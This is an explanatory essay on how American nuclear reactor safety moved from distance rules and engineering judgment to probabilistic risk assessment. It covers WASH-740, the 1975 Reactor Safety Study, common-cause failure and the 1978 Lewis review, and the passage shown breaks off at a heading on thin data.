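# How nuclear reactor safety moved from engineering judgment to probabilistic risk assessment, and what the same route would require for AI

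## How were reactors judged safe before the odds were calculated?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a complex installation will suffer a disaster when there have been too few disasters to calculate the rate from past cases. Analysts list what can go wrong, work out how likely each sequence of failures is, and estimate the harm it would do. American engineers developed the method for nuclear power plants, and its first full use was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called by its document number, WASH-1400. Anyone who now wants the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence has the same problem those engineers had, because the event has never happened and there is no record from which to calculate its frequency. For roughly 25 years before the study, officials had no credible estimate of the chance of a catastrophe when they decided which reactors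 were safe enough to run, though they tried several times to get one.

### What can go wrong in a reactor

A reactor produces heat by fission. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Rods that absorb neutrons control this chain reaction, and inserting them fully stops it. Pumps drive water through the core, where the fuel sits, and the water carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

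The danger of a power reactor comes from its fission products, the fragments of split nuclei that build up in the fuel. The reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, but these fragments are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat, after the chain reaction has stopped. *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy, gave a formula for this heat: t seconds after shutdown, a reactor that has run for a long time still produces about 0.07 × t^-0.2 of its normal power. That is 7% after one second, and it falls slowly from there. A reactor that normally produces 250,000 kilowatts of heat still produces about 11,000 after ten seconds and about 1,700 after a day.

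Operators cannot switch off decay heat, so cooling must continue after the reactor shuts down. If cooling fails, the fuel heats up and can melt. Overheating that ruins the fuel is called core damage. It need not hurt anyone outside the plant, because a steel pressure vessel surrounds the core and, in most American designs since the 1950s, a gas-tight containment building surrounds the vessel. A public catastrophe requires core damage and then an escape of radioactive material through both barriers.

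### Distance, containment and the credible accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear program from 1947, and from 1954 it had the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating it. For advice on hazards it set up a committee of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. The committee's first answer was distance. It wanted an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius given by a rule of thumb:

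distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The committee based the size of the zone on the worst accident it could imagine in a reactor with no containment, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). In that accident, half of the fission products escape in a cloud, and a person at the edge of the zone receives 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. A 10,000-kilowatt reactor needed one mile between it and the edge of the zone. The 250,000-kilowatt B reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State, needed five miles. A commercial plant generating a million kilowatts of electricity, and about three times that in heat, would need 17 miles.

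No probability appears in the formula. The committee assumed an accident would happen and calculated only how far away people had to be. It defended this approach by saying that, "in our present state of knowledge", it could not recommend that anyone settle closer. Bartel (2016) wrote *WASH-1400*, a history booklet, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The booklet reproduces a map on which the circles around the Hanford reactors extend beyond the edge of the reservation.

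A distance of 17 miles was also impractical for utilities, which wanted plants near their customers to save on transmission lines. Containment made that possible. In the early 1950s General Electric's designers had enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell because three cities lay within 30 miles. But nobody had a rule for how much closer to people a plant with good containment could be, so the AEC decided plant by plant. In 1958 its reviewers considered a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. By the applicant's own figures, a person who stood at the site boundary for eight hours after a complete meltdown would receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. The reviewers thought that accepting such a dose might imply a dose standard that was much too high. They still recommended the site, with conditions about leakage and extra land, and admitted that they were relaxing their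 earlier practice.

The AEC came to organize such decisions around the design-basis accident, one that reviewers judged credible and that a plant therefore had to withstand, whatever its probability. Loss of the outside power supply was credible, so every plant needed equipment to cope with it. A meteor strike was possible but not credible, so designers could ignore it. Designers also added margins through pessimistic assumptions, spare strength, and successive safeguards.

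Calling an accident "credible" was a judgment about its probability, which nobody had calculated. Engineers fully analyzed the accidents that experienced people considered credible and did not analyze the rest. The method also drew attention toward large, dramatic failures. In the late 1960s, General Electric complained that the AEC's list overlooked small mishaps that could grow into a serious accident, according to NRC historian Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021).

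### Attempts at a number

In 1950, Teller's committee had no probabilistic estimates of risk for reactors, though it remarked that other technologies had them. It said its worries about Hanford would go away if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million.

General Electric, which operated Hanford for the government, took up the idea. In 1953 its statistics director there wrote a memorandum, "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". The director reasoned that a disaster comes at the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so one could find the probability of the whole chain by examining each link separately and combining the results.

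PRA does this today, in broad terms. Eight months later, General Electric had concluded that it could not. According to Bartel, the staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor might fail, and the company kept its failure records in a form that did not suit the statistics. The statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. The company went on studying the failure rates of individual components, but in 1964 its staff conceded that the larger model still did not work.

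Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the next to ask how bad an accident could be. Companies would not build power reactors without protection against the claims that a catastrophe would bring, and Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover claims beyond what private insurers would take on. The AEC responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), or WASH-740, which Brookhaven National Laboratory helped to prepare. WASH-740 considered a reactor producing 500,000 kilowatts of heat about 30 miles from a major city. In its worst case, half of the fission products escaped, and the upper estimates were 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

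They had much more trouble with the odds. Reactors had not run long enough for experience to settle the matter. Building the figure up from separate factors failed because no one could put dependable values on them; nobody yet knew, for instance, what years of radiation would do to the metals in a reactor. That left asking specialists. Some replied that such a calculation was impossible. Others refused because a number would suggest that they knew more than they did. A few gave ranges, which Mazuzan and Walker report:

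| Accident | Range of estimates, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Major core damage, no escape from the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Escape from the vessel, but not from the containment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Major escape from the containment | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |

The estimated odds of the worst accident span a factor of 10,000. WASH-740 warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact", but still used them to calculate the risk to the public. With 100 reactors, 3,000 deaths per accident, and the most pessimistic odds of one in 100,000 per reactor per year, the expected toll was three deaths a year. Each person in the country therefore had about one chance in 50 million of dying this way in a given year, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents.

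Opponents of nuclear power quoted the casualty estimates without the odds. In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new edition of the study, hoping that better containment and newer safety equipment would lower the estimated damage. The estimate rose because reactors had grown. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the Brookhaven scientists assumed a plant generating a million kilowatts of electricity, a melted core, failed safety equipment, and a large hole in the containment. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one estimate put the deaths at 45,000. The scientists declined to give a probability for such an accident. AEC officials badly wanted one to present alongside these results, so Clifford Beck, the senior technical member of the regulatory staff, commissioned an estimate from Planning Research Corporation.

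Two answers came out of this, and they had almost nothing to do with each other. One started from operating experience. Exposure to accidents is measurable in reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year, and American reactors of various types had accumulated 1,500 of them. From this record the firm was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. The other answer rested on a mixture of judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and it came, by Wellock's account, to between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per year. (Beck's own draft, which Walker summarizes, mentioned a figure of perhaps one in a billion.)

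One in 500 reassured nobody: in a fleet of 1,000 reactors it allowed two catastrophes a year. The other answer was too good. At 10^-8, a reactor that had started up among the dinosaurs might have had a single accident by now. At 10^-16 one would wait some 700,000 times the age of the universe. (Bartel's booklet prints 10^-6 beside that comparison, which is a slip, since only 10^-16 fits.)

The AEC published neither its casualty estimates nor the odds of an accident. One commissioner, John Palfrey, had seen that the agency was in an awkward position because it was considering reactors in cities while asking Congress to renew the Price-Anderson Act. It was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. Palfrey urged publication but then gave in. In June 1965 the AEC sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, and when an activist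 asked for the new report, Palfrey replied that none existed.

### Why the small numbers were wrong

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts can easily produce a figure like 10^-16. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. With four pumps, all fail together once in a trillion. But suppose one failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump, such as a maintenance crew setting them all up wrongly. All four then fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred million times as often as under the assumption of independence, and adding a fifth pump would hardly help.

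This is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. Bartel reports that in 1965 AEC staff already saw it as the source of the large error in the contractor's probabilities.

A dispute over shutdown systems showed how large the error could be. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated that the control rods would fail to stop a reactor about once in every thousand times that operators or instruments called on them. His estimate allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, about 400 billion times lower than Epler's estimate. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figure "nonsense". Experts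 in the United States, Canada and Britain arrived at values between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a range that includes Epler's estimate.

The problem General Electric had in 1953 also remained. A calculation covers only the failures that somebody has thought of, and each one left out makes the plant look safer than it is. During the 1960s engineers borrowed fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to faults in its components, from the missile program, which helped them keep far better track of possible failures. Hanauer was still not persuaded. He wrote that the AEC had no adequate assurance that the analysts had considered every way a plant could fail, that their models matched the failures that would really occur, or that the data were good enough for prediction.

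### What an accident-free record can prove

The alternative was to wait and count. Let λ be the frequency of some accident per reactor-year; when the accident is core damage, λ is the core-damage frequency. Let T be the number of reactor-years that go by. Cut T into n short intervals. The chance of an accident in any one of them is λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λT/n)^n, and as the intervals get shorter this approaches e^(−λT). The chance of at least one accident is therefore

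P = 1 − e^(−λT)

The derivation assumes that λ is constant and that intervals are independent. If λ is one in 1,000 and 100 reactors run for ten years, T is 1,000 reactor-years and P is 63%.

The formula also gives an upper bound on λ when no accident has occurred. If T reactor-years pass without an accident, the usual convention is to reject any λ so high that the chance of such a record would be below 5%. The borderline case is e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. So T accident-free reactor-years show, at 95% confidence, only that the frequency is below about 3/T. For 1,500 reactor-years the bound is one in 500, the same as Planning Research's figure.

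By 1975, American commercial water-cooled reactors had run for roughly 200 reactor-years without a core-damage accident. That put the upper bound at 3/200, or 1.5% a year for each reactor. At that rate, which the record could not rule out, a fleet of 100 plants would average three such accidents every two years. The true frequency might have been far lower, as Planning Research had believed of its own bound ten years earlier, but 200 accident-free reactor-years were too few to show it.

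Waiting for more operating experience would not have helped much either. During the dispute over shutdown systems, the AEC's staff settled on an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and one in ten million for any single scenario. Showing one in a million by the 3/T rule takes three million reactor-years without an accident, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 1,000. Wellock remarked that establishing the smaller figure would take generations of experience, which if anything understates the time needed. λ would also have changed in the meantime, since utilities kept ordering larger plants of new designs while the old ones aged. McCullough and colleagues wrote in 1955 that reactor operators had been "exceedingly lucky" that no runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, and that nobody could count on the luck continuing.

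### The pressure for a new study

Through the early 1960s, the AEC could say that, whatever the odds of a meltdown, the containment would hold. But in 1966, reviewers of two large plants, in Illinois and New York, realized that a molten core might melt through the vessel and breach the building around it. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that the industry could no longer claim that the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. It now had to argue that such an accident was too improbable to worry about, which required an estimate of its probability.

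Outsiders then began asking for one. In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska and a critic of the AEC's weapons tests, requested the unpublished 1965 update. The agency refused but promised an entirely new study. It gave the study about $200,000 and a few members of an overworked staff, who made no progress. A new law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC left the worst reactor accidents out of its assessments, saying that their probability, which it judged to be 10^-8, was too low to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to support this with more than judgment. In 1971 a federal court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, ordered the AEC to consider a broader range of hazards.

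The Joint Committee was losing influence to rival committees in Congress. Saul Levine, an AEC staff member on loan to the committee, suggested a study of the agency's approach to safety, and the committee requested one in October 1971. That December, its staff pressed the regulators to proceed with the accident study they had promised Gravel. In January 1972, the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, where opponents accused it of silencing a witness from its own staff.

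In March Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom the AEC wanted as the study's independent leader. Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. Hanauer had a more basic doubt and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But he also wrote that a study of consequences alone would leave the risk unquantified, as WASH-740 had. The AEC hired Rasmussen to try to estimate the probabilities as well.

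## How did the 1975 Reactor Safety Study calculate the chance of a meltdown?

Rasmussen's team started in the summer of 1972 and took three years. Rasmussen worked part-time, so Saul Levine, the AEC staff member who had suggested a study to the Joint Committee, ran the project day to day. The study involved 60 people, took 70 person-years and cost about $4 million, according to its final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Only about ten of the people were AEC employees. The others came from national laboratories, universities and private firms, including Boeing, which supplied fault-tree analysts.

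Many specialists shared Hanauer's doubt about starting the study before anyone knew how to do it. Bartel writes that the safety community expected the data to be inadequate. NASA had adopted fault trees in the 1960s but was beginning to move away from them because the numbers they produced were so uncertain. The AEC conceded in its instructions to the team, dated August 4, 1972, that existing knowledge "probably will not permit a complete analysis" of improbable accidents.

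For most of a year the AEC's commissioners also disagreed about whether the team should estimate deaths as well as probabilities. James Ramey, perhaps the most influential commissioner, remembered how the 1965 update had gone wrong and wanted no casualty figures until the probabilities were convincing. In May 1973 Rasmussen won him over with a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million. Wellock calls the estimate more judgment than method, since Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then.

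The team analyzed two plants in detail. Surry 1, in Virginia, is a pressurized water reactor, in which the water around the core stays liquid under high pressure and heats a second circuit that makes the steam. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling water reactor, in which the water boils in the vessel itself. Each was the largest plant of its type then about to start up. The team extended the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. It argued that this would, if anything, overstate the risk, because most of the other plants would meet stricter design rules.

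### Event trees and fault trees

The team first chose core melt as the outcome to count. The term is narrower than core damage because overheating can ruin fuel without melting it. Most of a plant's radioactivity is in the fuel, and only melting could release a large part of it. To keep the problem manageable, the analysts assumed that either the whole core melted or none of it did.

Next they listed initiating events, the disturbances that can start an accident. Fuel melts only if it loses cooling or produces more heat than the cooling can remove, so the events fell into two main groups. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or valve breaks and water escapes. In a transient, a disturbance such as the loss of outside power means the reactor must shut down, and the core is in danger only if the shutdown or the cooling afterwards also fails.

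The analysts drew an event tree for each initiating event. This is a diagram that runs forward in time and branches at each safety function according to whether it works. Suppose a large pipe breaks and four functions matter afterwards: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Four yes-or-no branches make 2^4 = 16 paths. Nothing else on the list works without electricity, so about half of these paths are impossible and can be removed.

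The team originally planned to use fault trees for everything, but fault trees suited the failure of a single system much better than the interaction of many. The team therefore created event trees by adapting the decision trees that businesses already used to trace where a choice might lead.

Each branch of an event tree needs a probability, and few safety systems had failed often enough to supply one. This was the job of the fault trees, which work backward from a system's failure through two kinds of junction:

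- At an OR gate, any one of the faults below is enough, so their probabilities add. (The exact sum is slightly smaller, because both faults may occur, but for small probabilities the difference is negligible.)
- At an AND gate, all the faults below must occur together, so their probabilities multiply, provided that they are independent.

The analysts kept dividing each failure until they reached pumps, valves, switches and human actions for which somebody had a failure rate.

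### A worked example

Suppose a small pipe in a pressurized water reactor springs a leak. The study estimated that this happens once in 1,000 reactor-years for holes between half an inch and two inches across; the other numbers in this example are invented. After the leak, two safety functions must work in turn. First, pumps inject water from a tank. When the tank runs low, the operators must switch the pumps to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment, a step called recirculation.

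Either of two pumps can inject enough water, but both draw on the tank through one valve. Injection therefore fails if the valve sticks OR if pump A AND pump B fail. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts and each pump fails once in 100, then

P(injection fails) = 0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011

Let the operators get the switch to recirculation wrong once in 200 times, or 0.005. The event tree then has three paths:

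| Path after the leak | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection works, recirculation works | 0.001 × 0.9989 × 0.995 | 9.9 × 10^-4 | Core safe |
| Injection works, recirculation fails | 0.001 × 0.9989 × 0.005 | 5.0 × 10^-6 | Core melts |
| Injection fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 | 1.1 × 10^-6 | Core melts |

The two paths that end in a melt have a combined frequency of 6.1 × 10^-6 per reactor-year, or about one melt in 164,000 reactor-years. Operator error accounts for 82% of this. Adding a third pump would only reduce the total to 6.0 × 10^-6, whereas halving the operators' error rate would reduce it to 3.6 × 10^-6, so an engineer who looked only at the pumps would miss the larger improvement.

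The team's real sequences have the same form. One of the most important at Surry begins when the plant loses its outside power, which experience suggested would happen about once in five years. That also disables the normal means of removing heat. A backup system that feeds water to the steam generators then fails with a probability of 1.5 × 10^-4, and in a fifth of cases nobody restores the outside power within about an hour. The frequency of the sequence is

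0.2 × (1.5 × 10^-4) × 0.2 = 6 × 10^-6 per reactor-year

### Failures with a shared cause

The backup system's failure probability in that product assumes outside power has been lost. Without outside power, the system's electric pumps rely on diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared one of these generators, which could serve only one reactor at a time. With outside power available, the failure probability was 4 × 10^-5, nearly four times lower, and using that figure would have made the sequence look much rarer than it was.

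The estimates of the 1960s had been absurd because they neglected common-cause failure, so the team looked for shared causes at every stage. The event trees showed where one system could not run without another, and the fault trees were detailed enough to show where two systems shared a part. Analysts also checked whether the same crew would maintain several components and whether the accident itself could disable a safeguard. They found, for example, that a broken pipe might cause a pump's flywheel to burst, and that a fragment could then disable the emergency cooling. In many systems, mistakes by operators and maintenance crews contributed more to the chance of failure than faulty hardware did. Where whole systems had failed often enough for analysts to measure a failure rate, the calculated rate was close to the measured one.

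Sometimes the team knew that two failures were linked but not how strongly. In its treatment of earthquakes, a moderate shock disabled any one safety system with a probability of 0.001. If two systems failed independently, the chance of losing both was 10^-6; if they always failed together, it was 10^-3. The analysts took the geometric mean,

√(10^-6 × 10^-3) ≈ 3 × 10^-5

and allowed a factor of 30 either way. That covers the whole range, but they had no evidence that the truth lay near the middle of it.

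### Failure rates and their uncertainty

Nuclear plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, too few to give reliable failure rates for most components. The team took most of its rates from other industries, mainly fossil-fueled power stations and chemical works, where pumps and valves do similar jobs. It used reports of mishaps at nuclear plants in 1972 and 1973 to help check these rates. Reliability specialists judged how far to raise the rates for components that would have to work amid radiation and hot steam during an accident. Data on human error were sparse, so the team relied partly on judgment for those rates too.

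The analysts therefore gave each component a range of failure rates. Most ranges spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned 1,000. They described each range with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. For a median m and an error factor f, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between m/f and m × f. For a pump with a median failure probability of 0.01 and an error factor of 3, this range runs from one failure in 300 attempts to three in 100.

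A computer carried these ranges through the trees. It drew a value at random for every failure rate, calculated the result, and repeated this many times, so that the spread of the answers gave the range for the whole system. Engineers call this a Monte Carlo calculation. For a plain product of independent rates, one can get the overall error factor F by hand:

(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …

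Multiplying three rates that each have an error factor of 3 gives a result with an error factor of about 6.7, compared with 27 if all three were at their worst case. The errors partly cancel, because one rate is likely to be too high where another is too low. They would not cancel if the analysts had been too optimistic about every component.

This helped persuade the team that it could work with poor data. A designer choosing between two pumps might need failure rates accurate to within a factor of three, but someone asking whether a catastrophe is likely once in a thousand years or once in a million can tolerate errors of a factor of ten.

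### From a melted core to deaths outside the plant

Another part of the team worked out what the molten fuel would do next. It might burst the containment through steam pressure, blow it open in an explosion, or melt through the floor into the ground. Analysts sorted roughly 1,000 core-melt sequences into seven release categories for Surry and four for Peach Bottom. At Surry, about two-thirds of the melt probability fell in the mildest category, in which the fuel melts through the floor and the soil traps much of the radioactivity. Peach Bottom had a smaller containment, which gas pressure would probably rupture. A melt there would be less likely than at Surry but would release more radioactivity.

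The team then combined each release with weather and population. It took 90 weather samples from hourly records at six typical sites, counted the people living downwind of 68 reactor sites from census data, and assumed that many of those nearby would leave in time. This made 140,000 combinations, and the probability of each was the probability of the release times that of the weather times that of the population exposed. The largest death tolls needed a very large release, bad weather, and a wind blowing toward a crowded area, all at once:

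| Deaths within about a year | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest calculated) | 1 in a billion |

On these figures only one core melt in about 170 would kill more than ten people within a year.

### One in 20,000

Adding up the sequences gave a core-melt frequency of 6 × 10^-5 per reactor-year for Surry and 3 × 10^-5 for Peach Bottom. The 100-plant fleet would have about twice as many pressurized as boiling water reactors, so the weighted average was (2 × 6 + 3)/3 × 10^-5 = 5 × 10^-5, or one in 20,000, the figure people usually quote. The August 1974 draft had put it at one in 17,000. Both estimates are at least 50 times higher than the one in a million that nuclear experts had long repeated, and Wellock writes that the result surprised even Rasmussen.

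The team put the upper bound at 3 × 10^-4. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the central estimate means one chance in 200 of a melt each year. Over 30 years, the formula P = 1 − e^(−λT) gives a 14% chance of at least one melt at the central estimate and 59% at the upper bound. (The team advised against projecting its figures more than five or ten years ahead, because it expected plants to get safer.)

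The commercial record was too short to test the estimate, because at 5 × 10^-5 core melts per reactor-year, 200 reactor-years should have produced only 0.01 core melts. The team pointed to almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public, and inferred that the frequency was below 10^-3 per reactor-year. This is weak support for the estimate, because the 3/T rule gives a bound of 1.5 × 10^-3, which is 30 times higher. The bound also applies only to accidents that harm the public, and the team expected that most core melts would not.

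The total also covers only the accident sequences on the trees. The team admitted that it could not prove it had found all the important ones, though it thought a serious omission very unlikely. It left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate the probability of a deliberate attack. It had judged fires to be unimportant, but between the draft and the final report a large cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then calculated that fires might cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, which is 20% of the figure for everything else. It concluded that its judgment had been sound, since the addition fell within its error bounds. One omission of that size would change little, but the team could not tell from this calculation how many others there were.

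### Small leaks and ordinary shutdowns

Designers had long treated the sudden break of a large pipe as the accident to guard against. The trees for Surry pointed elsewhere:

| Initiating event at Surry | Frequency per reactor-year | Resulting core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break (hole over 6 inches) | 1 × 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| Smaller break (2 to 6 inches) | 3 × 10^-4 | 6 × 10^-6 |
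| Small leak (½ to 2 inches) | 1 × 10^-3 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| Transients | about 10 | 1 to 2 × 10^-5 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 × 10^-7 | 1 × 10^-7 |

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a small leak was ten times as likely as a large break, and that emergency cooling was not much more reliable for small leaks than for large breaks. Small leaks therefore accounted for about seven times as many predicted core melts. These figures supported General Electric's earlier complaint about overlooked small mishaps. Four years later, a small leak led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Human error also mattered, because after any leak at Surry, cooling eventually depended on operators switching correctly to recirculation.

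Pipe breaks added little to the estimated chance of a meltdown at Peach Bottom. The team expected the reactor to shut down about ten times a year, and each time the plant had to remove the decay heat. They put the chance of failing to do so at 1.6 × 10^-6 per shutdown, or about 2 × 10^-5 a year. The chance that the reactor would not shut down fast enough added another 1 × 10^-5 a year, based on roughly one failure in 800,000 attempts to shut down. That failure rate is far below Epler's estimate of one in 1,000, but about 500 million times General Electric's figure.

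Some of the results pointed to cheap fixes. At Surry, two valves in a row separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency pipes built for 600. If both valves failed, the pipes would almost certainly burst outside the containment. That would drain the reactor, disable part of its emergency cooling and open a path to the outside air. The team estimated the frequency at only 4 × 10^-6 per reactor-year, but this sequence accounted for much of the risk of a large release. One valve could fail without anyone noticing, and the plant could then keep running until the second failed. Testing each valve once a month would make the accident about 20 times less likely. That conclusion depends on how the plant is built and tested, and it would hold even if the study's total estimate of one in 20,000 were badly wrong.

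### Meteors, dams and air crashes

Ramey had also asked for a comparison between nuclear and everyday risks, and this became the executive summary. Its charts plot how often various disasters in the United States kill more than a given number of people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also listed average intervals between disasters that kill at least 1,000:

| Disaster | Average interval |
|---|---|
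| Hurricane | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 50 years |
| Explosion | 120 years |
| Fire | 200 years |
| Release of toxic gas | 1,000 years |
| Air crash | 2,000 years |
| Meteorite | 1 million years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 million years |

Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in 1974, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. According to Bartel, critics objected that poker odds are far more certain than the odds of a reactor accident.

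Many of the other curves were also partly guesswork. The hurricane curve was based on 73 years of records, but no air crash had killed 1,000 people, so the team extended the air crash curve by estimating what would happen if an airliner fell on a full stadium. It assumed that 20 dams had large populations below them, that each dam failed once in 10,000 years, and that half of the failures would kill 10,000 people. That gives 20 × 10^-4 × 0.5 = 10^-3 per year, or one such disaster in 1,000 years. For meteorites, the team scaled a worldwide estimate down to the land area of the United States.

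The charts also count only people who die soon after the accident. The team left out delayed deaths from reactors because, according to a footnote, it had no such figures for dams or air crashes. This makes little difference for most disasters, but radiation kills mainly through cancers that appear years later. In the worst accident the team calculated, 3,300 people would die early, and cancer would then kill up to 1,500 a year for about 30 years, or about 45,000 in all. Averaged over all accidents, a year's operation of 100 reactors would cause about two deaths from cancer and 0.003 early deaths, and the charts include only the early deaths.

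According to notes beneath the charts, the reactor accident frequencies could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, and the numbers of deaths by a factor of 4. For the other disasters, the frequency of the largest on record could be up to 5 times higher than shown or 20 times lower. The team therefore claimed to know the frequency of reactor accidents that had never happened more precisely than that of the worst hurricane in American history.

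## Why were the study's error bounds rejected?

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, it told the public that the work was sound and that nuclear plants posed very little risk compared with other hazards. Morris Udall, an Arizona congressman whose House committee oversaw the NRC, thought people were relying on the study too heavily. He recalled in *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study's supporters had used it to help pass the Price-Anderson limit on the industry's liability. Udall's committee held hearings in June 1976, and in March 1977 he asked the NRC to have a group that included outside critics write a new executive summary. The agency declined but agreed to appoint a panel to review the study and the criticism of it.

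Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the seven-member panel. Saul Levine, who had run the study day to day and now directed the NRC's research, recruited Lewis and helped him choose the others. They picked critics of the study, supporters, and people who had taken no side.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but rejected the stated precision of the results. They wrote that event trees and fault trees only apply logic, so it made no sense to call them fundamentally flawed, and that the NRC should use them more. Rasmussen's team had said that its results could be wrong by a factor of 5 either way. The panel was certain that this margin was too small, but wrote that "we cannot say by how much."

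The panel also could not tell whether the core-melt estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because it had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. The team had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency and had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit, which raised the estimate. It had also handled common-cause failure badly, which lowered the estimate, and might have missed whole accident sequences, which would have lowered it further. Lewis told the television audience that nuclear power was not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that they now knew less clearly how safe it was. He believed that Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

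### Three control rods

The panel's best example concerns the control rods of a boiling water reactor. The team needed the probability that three particular neighboring rods would all fail to enter the core when the reactor had to shut down. Experiments had put the chance for a single rod at one in 10,000, but nobody knew how often one cause would stop several rods together. The team therefore calculated two extreme cases:

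- If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-12.
- If 1% of single-rod failures have a cause that stops all the rods, the chance is 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6.

These answers differ by a factor of a million. The team took their geometric mean, as it had done for earthquakes:

√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9

The team called this the square-root bounding model. Lewis and colleagues wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They considered the independent case absurd, yet the model gave it as much weight as the other case. A more absurd assumption would have made the reactor look safer. Lowering that case's figure to 10^-18, for example, would have lowered the geometric mean to 10^-12. The arithmetic mean of the team's two figures is (10^-12 + 10^-6)/2, or about 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the team's answer. (The panel rounded this mean to 10^-6.)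 The arithmetic mean is no better justified, since it gives even odds to a model that nobody believes. For such cases, the panel advised stating bounds and carrying them through the rest of the calculation instead of giving a single number.

Engineers have a simpler way to allow for shared causes, called the beta factor. It is the fraction β of a component's failures whose cause also disables the others of its kind. If one component fails with probability p, the chance that n of them all fail is about

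βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With several components, the second term becomes negligible, which leaves βp. The team's upper case uses this formula with β = 0.01. The team's final answer of 10^-9 implies β = 0.00001, meaning that only one rod failure in 100,000 would have a cause that also stopped the neighboring rods. Showing this would require a record of hundreds of thousands of rod failures.

The effect on a whole plant depends on how much its safety relies on duplicate equipment. In the earlier example of a small leak, two pumps each failed once in 100 attempts. With β = 0.1, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, but the frequency of a melt rises only from 6.1 × 10^-6 to 7.1 × 10^-6, because operator error accounts for most of that frequency. Peach Bottom's core-melt estimate was more sensitive to mistakes about how often duplicate equipment fails together, because failure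 to shut down made up about a third of it.

The panel preferred an estimate that NRC staff had since made from a real failure, the defective shutdown relays at the Kahl reactor in West Germany. Their plastic coating had not cured properly. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would last two weeks on average before anyone found it, so the chance that it would be present when the reactor needed to shut down was

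(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 6 × 10^-5

or one in 17,000, which is four or five times the study's figure. (The one in 800,000 behind Peach Bottom's total is lower because it also allows for an automatic pump shutdown, which made a melt ten times less likely.) One event is weak evidence for a rate, and Lewis and colleagues recognized that Kahl might have been a fluke. However, a similar fault had turned up during tests at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before it started operating.

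### Thin data and lost uncertainty

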